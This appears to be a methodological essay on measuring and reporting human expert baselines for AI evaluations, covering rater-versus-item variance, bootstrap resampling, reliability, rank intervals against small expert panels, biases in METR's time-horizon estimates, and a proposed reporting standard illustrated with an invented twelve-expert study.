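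A simple measure is the average squared error. Each researcher who prefers A counts as 1 and each who prefers B counts as 0, and the error is the average squared difference between these numbers and the model's probability for A. If three-quarters of the researchers prefer A, a model that answers 75% has an error of 0.1875, while a model that answers 50% or 100% has an error of 0.25. A model therefore gets the lowest error by predicting the actual share of researchers who prefer A.

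Omar and colleagues propose a related change to their own test for studies meant to preserve disagreement. Under this change, a model fails if it makes the panel agree much more than the humans did, because that would hide real differences between them.

Four researchers are too few to measure a split accurately. Even if the field were evenly divided, four researchers chosen at random would split three to one or agree unanimously 62.5% of the time. Scoring a model on such small panels would partly reward it for predicting which four people took part.

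## How sure a baseline from a few experts can be

Every human baseline depends on two samples: the people who took the test and the items they judged. A different draw of either would have given a different result. Researchers can often add items easily, especially when a model writes them, but extra items can't make up for having few people.

### People and items

Suppose every rater judges every item and the baseline is their average score. The model that splits a score into item, rater and leftover parts also gives the variance of this average. With *N* items and *K* raters, it is

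item variance ÷ *N* + rater variance ÷ *K* + remaining variance ÷ *NK*

Take experts who pick the better of two proposals 60% of the time on average. If a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one 0, a single answer has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 × 100² = 2,400. Suppose 400 of this comes from some pairs being harder than others, 100 from some raters being better than others (a standard deviation of 10 points), and the other 1,900 from everything else. With 10 raters and 100 items, the variance of the average is

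400 ÷ 100 + 100 ÷ 10 + 1,900 ÷ 1,000 = 4 + 10 + 1.9 = 15.9

The standard error is the square root of this, 4.0 points.

| Raters | Items | Item part | Rater part | Remainder | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 100 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.3 points |

Judging ten times as many items reduces the standard error by less than a fifth. With ten raters, it can't fall below 3.2 points, because the rater part stays at 10 however many items they judge. The last row has the same number of judgements as the second, 10,000, but they come from more people. An analyst who treated the judgements as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.5 points for both rows, which is less than a sixth of the correct value for ten raters.

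The number of experts matters even more when a model judges the same items. Hard items lower both the model's score and the experts', so much of the uncertainty from the choice of items cancels out of the difference between them, but the uncertainty from the choice of experts remains.

An analyst can leave out the rater part only if the claim is about the particular people who took part, such as "these ten researchers average 60%." An analyst who claims that "AI safety researchers average 60%" needs to include it, because a different ten researchers might have a different average.

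### Resampling raters and items together

The formula requires every rater to judge every item, which real studies seldom manage. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by drawing new samples from the data it already has. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, draws the two samples separately. For a human baseline, the steps are:

1. Draw *K* raters at random from the *K* who took part, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
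2. Draw *N* items in the same way.
3. Collect the judgements that the drawn raters made on the drawn items. In an example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), a participant drawn twice and an item drawn three times make each of their shared judgements count six times.
4. Calculate the average, repeat the process thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

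No bootstrap is exact for data of this kind, as Peter McCullagh proved in 2000, but *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) reports that drawing raters and items separately makes the variance only slightly too large. In the example with 10 raters and 100 items, the standard error would typically be about 4.3 points instead of 4.0. With very few experts, the variance can instead be too small. Resampling two experts captures only half of the variance between experts, because it cannot add anyone who never took part.

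Neither of the main studies of research taste resamples its experts. Baig and colleagues resample prompts when they put intervals around agreement rates. The same ten researchers appear across the prompts, so the intervals don't show how much the rates might change with ten other people. Jaffe and Sherburn resample tasks and model runs. Not resampling experts matters less in their study because each expert attempted only one task. An unusually good expert lowers that task's multiplier, so resampling the tasks also captures differences between experts. It would still miss anything that affected all the experts, such as recruiting from unusually strong laboratories.

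Items can also be correlated with one another. The chart of results in *TASTE* treats the 92 pairs as independent coin tosses when marking the scores that chance could produce, but the pairs reuse 50 proposals. If a model ranks the proposals at random, it places Proposal A above B half the time and above C half the time. It places A above both a third of the time, because each of the three is equally likely to rank first, whereas independent results would give a quarter. If the labels favour A in both pairs, the model's results on them have a correlation of 1/3.

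Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and because of the score-gap filter, each is usually labeled the better proposal in all its pairs or the worse one in all of them. Ten independent pairs would contribute 10 units of variance, but ten pairs with correlations of 1/3 contribute 10 + (10 × 9 ÷ 3) = 40. This raises the benchmark's total from 92 units to 4 × 40 + 52 = 212, and widens the range of scores that chance would usually produce from 40–60% to about 35–65%. Fable 5's 60% is well inside the wider range, while the researchers' 77% is outside it.

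### How many raters each item needs

Adding items does nothing to make the label on any one item more trustworthy. That depends on how many people judged it. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how quickly the reliability of their average score rises:

| Reliability of one rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 27 |
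| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 12 |
| 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 6 |

The bottom row is typical of journal reviewers, and the middle row is typical of many grant reviewers. The top row is close to the 0.09 implied by the researchers' first ratings in *TASTE*. At 0.09, the average of four researchers' ratings has a reliability of 0.28, and two panels of four would agree on only 59% of pairs. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take about 30 researchers per proposal, three times as many as took part in the whole study.

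If researchers weigh importance and novelty differently, a sample of 30 can give a quite precise estimate of the group's average preference even though many members don't share it.

### Dividing a fixed budget

More raters per item usually means fewer items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) looked for the best balance between the two when the total number of ratings is fixed. They fitted a simulation to five sets of human labels, including 107,620 social media comments that people had rated for toxicity. In the simulation, Model A answered each item in the same proportions as people did, while Model B's proportions included some random noise. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with between 1 and 500 ratings per item, and recorded when a statistical test detected that A was better.

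The best way to divide the budget between items and ratings per item depended mainly on the measure used to score the models. Accuracy compares a model's most common answer on each item with people's, while total variation compares the full spread of answers. For each measure, the table shows the smallest budget that was enough, and the best number of ratings per item at that budget, when noise made up 30% of Model B's answers.

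| Human labels | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, rated in 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Collecting more ratings per item can make accuracy less useful for comparing models, because a majority vote hides Model B's noise. Both models' most common answers improve, and B's accuracy catches up with A's. If the total number of ratings is fixed, there are also fewer items, which makes the comparison less certain. In one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings, A had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rating per item, but only 23% of the time with 250 ratings on each of ten items.

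Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are divided well between items and raters. But at 120 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments. Eight research proposals might reveal a difference between two simulated models but could not represent a field. Pandita and colleagues also had no budget to check their results by collecting new ratings.

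Their simulation draws each answer separately, so no rater is consistently harsh or lenient. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds these lasting differences between raters and finds that studies then need larger budgets and more raters. On one measure, the best number of raters for the chatbot conversations rose from 40 to 100.

Two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* found that, at a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* found that rating every document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

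The variance formula may explain why both can be right. If a new person makes each judgement and the result is a simple average, the variance of that average is the item variance divided by the number of items, plus the remaining variance divided by the total number of ratings. For a fixed number of ratings, the second term doesn't change, so spreading them over more items is always better. But a study of how opinion splits on each item needs more ratings per item, because one or two can't show the split.

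A baseline for average accuracy should therefore use many people, even if each makes only a few judgements. In the earlier example, ten people judging the same 100 pairs gave a standard error of 4.0 points. If 100 people each judged ten different pairs, the standard error would fall to 1.8 points with the same total of 1,000 judgements. But each person's own score would have a standard error of about 15 points, so this design would give a poor estimate of the spread between experts.

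### Where a model ranks among experts

A model can beat every expert in a small study and still lose to most experts in the field. If it would beat a share *p* of the reference group, its chance of beating three members picked at random is *p*³, which is about 2.5% when *p* is 0.29. So by the usual two-sided 95% standard, beating 3 of 3 is compatible with beating as few as 29% of the group.

For 9 of 10, the lower limit is the share at which a model would beat at least nine people 2.5% of the time:

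10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰ = 0.025

The solution is 0.56, so the model may beat only 56% of the group. These intervals are exact whether or not scores follow a bell curve.

| Experts the model beat | Share of the reference group it may beat |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 9 of 10 | 56% to 99.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |

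A model has to beat six out of six experts before this kind of interval excludes a tie with the median expert. To show that it beats at least 90% of the group, it would have to beat 36 out of 36.

The same arithmetic applies to a best-of-*n* baseline. The best of three people is at the 75th percentile on average, but in one study out of 40 that person will be below the 29th. *TasteVal* reduces this risk by averaging over eight tasks with different experts.

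### Who took part, and under what conditions

All of these intervals assume that the experts are a random sample of the reference group. In practice, researchers recruit people they can reach. The ten raters in *TASTE* came from MATS, a fellowship programme, and Constellation, a research centre. People who share mentors and lunch tables may also share opinions. If the views of people from one network have a correlation of ρ, then *K* of them provide as much information about the wider field as this many independent people:

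*K* ÷ (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

If answers from people in the same network have a correlation of 0.2, ten of those people provide as much information as 3.6 independent people. No number of people from that network would provide more information than five independent people, so recruiting from a second network would help more than adding people from the first.

Scores can also depend on how close a proposal is to the rater's specialty. Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators gave higher scores to proposals further from their own work. Ten people judging proposals for 45 prompts must sometimes have worked outside their specialties, which could have raised some scores. Jaffe and Sherburn instead chose experts with research experience directly related to their task.

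The two studies also gave people very different amounts of time. A rater in *TASTE* had about six minutes to judge a proposal alone, while the median expert in *TasteVal* worked for 67 hours. No *TasteVal* expert reached the 120-hour limit, so time probably did not limit them.

They did have to learn an unfamiliar way of working. An automated monitor checked each experiment description before the coding agent saw it. It rejected 5.6 descriptions per run from the best human attempts and 0.5 from Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the human rejections were for missing necessary detail. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten. Rejections used no computing time, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard them as clear evidence that the set-up disadvantaged people. Still, a practice task would have removed doubt about this.

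The tools experts are allowed to use affect what a baseline measures. *TasteVal* let its experts use the coding agent but banned AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. This rule is right for comparing a model with unaided human judgement. A laboratory deciding whether to let a model run experiments alone would want to compare it with researchers who use AI as they normally do, and those researchers might score higher.

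Some baselines in AI safety have far fewer people. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days on ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and closed 23% of the performance gap they were working on. AI agents then closed 97% of it after 800 hours of combined work. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have had about 112 hours between them. A third researcher probably wouldn't reverse the result, but two people are too few to show how much researchers differ.

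Anthropic gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each for another study, which tested whether AI agents can correct faults such as deception and flattery in models. An AI system that beat all 28 on one problem would probably beat at least 88% of their reference group. But the study covered ten types of fault, so an even split would leave only about three people per fault.

### METR's long tasks

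The cost of human time is a particular problem for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half of the time. METR therefore needs human times for every task. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But only five of the 31 had measured human times, down from six of the 14, and the other 26 had only estimates.

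Estimated task lengths are a poor substitute for measured ones. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length, so a task labelled as eight hours could easily take two hours or 32. One person's measured time is within a factor of three in 80% of cases. If three people succeed, their average should be within a factor of about 1.8.

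These errors add bias as well as noise. A task is more likely to be among the longest on the list if someone has overestimated its length, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled. METR calculates that correcting for this might reduce the best models' time horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Its published intervals omit this source of error but account for the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty.

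Leaving out failed attempts creates a bias in the other direction. METR uses the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded. According to a review of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the others gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. Suppose five people would need 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours for a task. Only the first three finish within the limit, and their geometric mean is 4 hours. The geometric mean for all five would be 8 hours, so leaving out the failures halves the estimate.

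METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its human times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project. Its participants average about five years of relevant experience, but they start each task knowing as little about the project as a new employee would. Nobody has shown that these biases cancel out.

Pay also matters. METR offered bonuses for speed or success, but critics doubt that these motivated people enough on the longest tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR recorded how often people succeeded, yet usually reports models at fixed success rates instead of comparing them with people. One alternative is to find the task length at which a model becomes less reliable than people.

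That measure is extremely sensitive to the human baseline. The title of one forum post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, gives an absurdly large figure. A comment on the post cites a sensitivity analysis that assumes better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. Under that assumption, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 35.9 minutes. The estimated date when models match people moves much less, from early to late 2026.

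METR said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed much longer tasks. By May it had added several models, corrected a statistical mistake and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its log of updates up to then records no new human times for the long tasks. Having three people spend eight hours on each of the 26 unmeasured tasks would take 624 hours and cost about $74,000 at $119 an hour, the average rate for *TasteVal*'s experts. The true cost would be higher, because some tasks take longer than eight hours and some people would fail.

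## Reporting the baseline as a distribution

Researchers who report a human baseline as one number usually still have each expert's results. Printing those results takes a few lines and lets readers make the comparison they need.

### What published baselines leave out

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to assess how researchers had collected and documented 115 human baselines for AI models. They based the checklist on recommendations for designing, running and reporting baselines, which they drew from the literature on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods lack the rigour and documentation needed to measure differences between people and models reliably, although developers often claim "super-human" performance.

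One gap is in how developers describe the reference group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) cites Wei's team on developers who claim that a model is above the human average without defining how expert the humans were. Their expertise can determine whether the claim is true. In Gong and colleagues' study of management research, the average editor placed 36.2% of pitches in the right tier and the average junior researcher 31.7%, so a model that got 34% right would be above the average for junior researchers but below the average for editors.

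McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and wrote a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. For human baselines, they want developers to describe who took part, how they recruited participants and got them to perform at their best, and how the human test differed from the model's. In their summary checklist, they request measures of uncertainty around the model's score, but for people they request only "human performance statistics", which a developer could satisfy by reporting just a mean.

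Developers don't yet meet even this standard consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares it with three companies' reports from spring 2025. All three companies included several of the recommended details, but many were included inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

Two more recent proposals would compare AI systems with the whole human distribution. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that an AI system's level should represent a proportion of that distribution rather than a single point such as "average person" or "expert". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, proposes calculating the percentage of people a system outperforms on each of ten cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning.

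Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in such a comparison: the quality of the tasks, whether they measure the intended ability, and randomness in the system's answers. They don't list the choice of people, which matters little in the large samples they recommend but a great deal in a panel of ten or twelve experts.

### A standard for research judgement

Researchers who report a human baseline for research judgement should:

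1. Name the reference group and explain how they recruited people from it.
2. Choose the headline statistic before collecting any data.
3. Show every expert's result.
4. Give the median, the quartiles, the range and the number of experts.
5. Give the share of experts whom the model beats, with an interval.
6. Show how the verdict changes under other reasonable statistics.
7. Release the individual ratings without names.

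An invented study shows how this works. Its reference group is people who have worked full time on AI safety for at least two years. Twelve of them, from several organisations, each judge the same 50 pairs of research ideas, and later experiments have settled which idea in each pair worked better. An expert who can't choose gets half a mark, just as Baig and colleagues give a model half credit when it puts the probability at exactly 50%. A model judges the same pairs and scores 62%. In order, the percentage scores are:

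41, 46, 48, 50, 52, 53, 55, 57, 60, **62 (the model)**, 63, 68, 74

The experts' mean is 55.6% and their median is 54%. The lower and upper quartiles are 49% and 61.5%, so about half the panel falls between those values.

These numbers describe only experienced AI safety researchers. Burnell and colleagues want to measure general cognitive ability, so they propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A model could easily beat most of that sample at judging research ideas and still lose to most researchers. *IdeaTaste* uses a third reference group, the research community whose later papers it uses for comparison. It defines taste descriptively, so a high score means a model anticipated what the community chose to do, which is not necessarily the best research.

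Showing every expert's result is useful only if each expert judged enough items. In *TASTE*, each researcher helped check between 1 and 43 of the benchmark's 92 labels, so some individual scores would be almost pure chance. Giving everyone the same items avoids this problem and makes the scores comparable. If experts' specialties require them to judge different items, researchers can compare the model with each expert on that expert's items.

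### One model, several verdicts

The reason for choosing the headline statistic in advance is that the same results support opposite headlines.

| Human figure | Score | The model, at 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 54% | Ahead by 8 points |
| Mean | 55.6% | Ahead by 6.4 |
| Best of two experts, on average | 61.1% | Ahead by 0.9 |
| Best of three experts, on average | 64.3% | Behind by 2.3 |
| Majority vote of all twelve | About 65% if they err independently | Behind by about 3 |
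| Best of all twelve | 74% | Behind by 12 |

The rows for two and three experts average over every possible group of that size from the twelve. If the experts mostly made the same mistakes, their vote would score closer to 56% and the model would beat it.

A company that wanted its model to look superhuman could compare it with the median expert, and a sceptic could compare it with the best expert, without either saying anything false. Writing a plan in advance removes the temptation to pick whichever comparison suits. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, lists a plan among the steps to take before a test begins. It also recommends a pilot to calibrate the baseline.

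Besides the statistic, the plan should specify how to treat ties, how many attempts each side gets, and which experts and pairs to exclude. In *TASTE*, the human figure could move by up to 12 points depending on which pairs were excluded.

The share of experts whom the model beats is a good headline statistic for most purposes. It means the same thing on any scale and, unlike the best score, does not tend to rise as the panel grows. In the example, the share is nine out of twelve, or 75%. This is also the best simple estimate of the model's chance of outscoring another expert drawn at random from the same group, counting a tie as half a win.

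The 95% interval for that chance runs from about 43% to 95%, so the model might be slightly worse than the typical researcher or better than nearly all of them. The interval for the experts' median is also wide, running from the third-lowest score (48%) to the third-highest (63%), and it includes the model's 62%.

Both intervals account only for the uncertainty from which experts were sampled. The model's score is also uncertain, with a standard error of 6.9 points, because it judged only 50 pairs. One standard error lower, at 55%, it would have beaten six experts and tied with a seventh, and one standard error higher, at 69%, it would have beaten eleven. Its 6.4-point lead over the expert mean is smaller than the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Resampling both experts and pairs would give an interval that accounts for both sources of uncertainty.

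### Taking out the luck

Some of the spread between the experts is luck too. Twelve people of exactly equal ability would still get different scores on 50 pairs, just as 50 coin tosses don't always produce 25 heads. If every expert had a 55.6% chance of judging each pair correctly, the standard deviation of their scores would be

√(0.556 × 0.444 ÷ 50) = 0.070, or 7.0 percentage points

The standard deviation of the actual scores is 9.5 points. Variances add, so we can subtract the part due to chance. The variance of the scores is 89 and chance accounts for 49 of it, which leaves 40 for real differences in ability. The standard deviation of true ability is the square root of 40, or about 6.3 points.

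Real differences therefore make up 40 ÷ 89, or 45%, of the variance in scores. This is the reliability of one expert's score, and it determines how far to pull each score back towards the mean:

corrected score = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

For the best expert, this gives 55.6 + 0.45 × (74 − 55.6), or about 64%, which is the score we should expect if that expert judged 50 new pairs. The weakest expert's score rises from 41% to about 49%. The model trails the best expert by 12 points on the test but by only about 2 after the correction.

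The correction also affects the model's rank. If 62% were the model's true accuracy and the experts' true accuracies followed a bell curve, the model would be better than about 85% of the reference group, because some of the experts who outscored it were lucky. But the model may have been lucky as well. Allowing for the standard error of its score gives

6.4 ÷ √(6.3² + 6.9²) = 0.69 standard deviations

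which corresponds to a 75% chance that the model is truly better than a randomly drawn expert. This happens to match the simple count of nine out of twelve.

With only twelve experts, the estimate of the true spread is very rough. Its 95% interval runs from zero to about 14 points, so the data are barely enough to show that the experts differ in ability. The calculation also assumes that all the pairs are equally hard. If their difficulty varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, chance would explain 6.4 points of spread instead of 7.0, and the estimated true spread would rise to about 6.9.

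Increasing the number of pairs per expert to 200 would reduce the standard deviation produced by chance to 3.5 points and raise the reliability of each expert's score from 0.45 to 0.76. Adding experts would not make any one expert's score more reliable, but it would give a better estimate of the spread among experts.

Researchers should apply the same check to models, especially when they report the best of many. The 19 models in *TASTE* scored between 41% and 60%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. On 92 independent pairs, the scores of equally able models would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points by chance. Chance could therefore explain the whole ranking, and the best guess for Fable 5 on a new set of pairs would be close to the models' average of 52%, not the 60% it scored. This may be too pessimistic, because models often make the same mistakes, which narrows the spread that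 chance produces, and Fable 5's score rose steadily enough with reasoning effort to suggest some real ability. Still, the results in *TASTE* give little reason to believe that the models differ much.

### How to write the result

Here is a misleading report of the invented study:

> The model outperforms expert researchers at judging research ideas, scoring 62% to their 56%.

Readers will assume that the model beat most or all experts in the field. They will not learn that the study had only twelve, or that three of them did better than the model. Someone with the opposite view could write something equally misleading:

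> AI still falls short of human experts at judging research ideas, scoring 62% to their 74%.

A sound report needs more words:

> On 50 pairs of research ideas, the model scored 62%. Twelve experienced AI safety researchers scored between 41% and 74%, with a median of 54% and quartiles of 49% and 61.5%. The model beat nine of the twelve, which is consistent with it beating anywhere from 43% to 95% of such researchers. The model's lead over their average could be due to chance.

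An abstract or a news story may not have room for all that, but it can say, "The model scored higher than nine of twelve AI safety researchers." This sentence is shorter than either misleading version, gives the size of the panel, and shows that some experts did better.

Releasing the 600 individual answers would let other people check these claims and answer questions the study left open, which the twelve total scores don't allow. They could calculate the vote instead of guessing at it, see whether the experts made the same mistakes, or find a group of experts who agree with one another and disagree with the rest.

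### Studies that showed more than one human figure

Several studies already do part of this. In 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues published RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks in AI research engineering, with results from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. They reported that 82% of the attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution, which a mean alone would not have shown.

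They also varied the time allowed. The best AI agents of that period scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents when each side had 32 hours spread over several attempts. Those agents are long out of date, but the results show that which side scores higher can depend on how the comparison is set up.

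The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, ranked a model among individual experts. Its 322 questions concern problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the test. Readers can't tell from these two scores how many experts beat the model, but Götting's team also reported that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, even within their specialties.

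A much larger panel allows a more precise rank. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) shows where GPT-4.5 falls on a chart of 555 people's errors. The model outperformed all 555, or 553 when it was limited to whole-number ratings, as they were. If the participants were a random sample, beating all 555 would show that the model beats at least 99.3% of the group they came from. The participants rated different sets of scenarios, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only the scenarios each person had rated, and got almost the same result.

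However, this study measured error as distance from the group's average rating. Someone with unusual but sincere views about good manners would have a large error without being wrong. The model's rank shows that the model predicts average opinion better than individuals' own opinions do. Agreement scores for research taste have the same problem.

*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) compares the full distributions of human and GPT-4o scores on emotion-recognition tests, matching the weakest human results with the model's weakest and so on up to the strongest. GPT-4o scored higher throughout, and its lead was largest at the bottom, reaching 40 percentage points near the third percentile on one test. Yet according to the paper's subtitle, the wisdom of crowds beat the wisdom of AI, so a reader who saw only one of these results would get the wrong impression of the other.

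Smaller studies can report every participant's score. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) gives each person's scores for marking up medical recordings with and without AI help. Without AI help, they averaged 0.42 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

The Unjournal is an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research publicly. Its evaluators rate papers on percentile scales and add an interval to show how sure they are. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a project to compare the human evaluations of 59 papers with ratings and intervals from OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro.

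These intervals help distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. Suppose one evaluator puts a paper at the 60th percentile and another at the 85th. If their intervals are 45 to 75 and 80 to 90, they disagree, and it may be worth asking them why. If the intervals are 35 to 85 and 55 to 95, both are unsure and their views are compatible. People often make such intervals too narrow, so an apparent disagreement may still result from overconfidence. The weak, medium and strong confidence ratings in *TASTE* are a coarser version of the same idea.

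*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn) partly reports its human baseline as a distribution. Its main table gives an interval for every model but lists the expert baseline as 1.00 with no interval. One of its charts, however, shows the median of all the human attempts and a band from the 30th to the 70th percentile. The chart shows scores pooled over the eight tasks, so it doesn't show how much the experts' compute multipliers varied. A table of the 24 attempts would show that variation.

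### Cost, small panels, privacy and thresholds

The cost of experts, the most obvious objection, is manageable for judging proposals. Fifty pairs contain up to 100 proposals, which would take each expert up to ten hours at the six minutes per proposal that *TASTE* allowed. Twelve experts would need up to 120 hours, or about $14,300 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use for salaries. That is less than the cost of two expert attempts at a *TasteVal* task.

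The objection is much stronger for tasks like those in *TasteVal*, where one attempt cost $9,123. Having twelve experts attempt each of the eight tasks would cost about $876,000, compared with about $219,000 for the 24 attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn paid for. But they could learn more from those attempts at no extra cost. If experts vary by a similar amount on every task, they can combine the differences within tasks into a single estimate of the spread. With 24 attempts at eight tasks, this estimate would be based on 16 independent differences, more than the 11 that a panel of twelve provides on one task.

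Small panels make poor histograms. With twelve scores, moving the edges of the bars can change the shape of the chart, and a smooth curve would suggest detail that the data don't contain. A row of twelve dots, with the model's score marked among them, avoids both problems. The quartiles are also uncertain. The panel's upper quartile is 61.5%, but we can say with 95% confidence only that the reference group's upper quartile is no higher than 74%, the best expert's score. The second-highest score, 68%, would not be a safe limit, because there is a 16% chance that at most one of twelve experts comes from the group's top quarter. With only three or four experts, it is better to list the scores and leave out the quartiles.

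Privacy is harder to protect. Baig and colleagues label their researchers only as R0 to R9, but all ten came from two named organisations, so people who work there may be able to guess who is who. Publishing item-by-item ratings is riskier than publishing total scores. If any two of twelve experts typically agree on 55% of pairs, someone who remembers ten of one expert's answers could pick out that expert's ratings about 97% of the time. An expert whose low score became public might reasonably refuse to take part again.

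Researchers can reduce the risk by asking for consent before the study, publishing total scores in order without labels, and keeping comments and job histories separate from ratings. They can also restrict access to the detailed data. Baig and colleagues share theirs with AI safety researchers on request. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show them to an independent body and include its statement in the report. Researchers could do the same with private ratings, and the independent body could recalculate the published figures from them.

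People who set policy often need one number. For example, a company's safety rules may require extra precautions once a model reaches expert level, and a distribution alone doesn't determine when that has happened. The company could add a rule that counts the threshold as passed when the whole 95% interval for the share of experts the model beats is above 50%, and as not passed when the whole interval is below 50%.

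With twelve experts, the model would pass if it beat at least ten and fall short if it beat two or fewer. Any result from three to nine, including the nine in the example, would be inconclusive, so the rule needs a default. If a mistake could be dangerous, the company should act as though the model had passed until it has tested more experts. With 24 experts, the model would pass if it again beat three-quarters of them, because the interval for 18 out of 24 starts at 53%.

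Burnell and colleagues describe a system at the 99th percentile of the human sample on all ten abilities as one that matches almost anyone in the sample. They note that beating the sample's best person would be a somewhat stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Higher thresholds need far larger panels. Showing with the same confidence that a model beats 99% of a reference group would require it to beat every one of nearly 370 people. Few specialties in AI safety have that many researchers, so a policy that required such proof would be impossible to apply in most of them.
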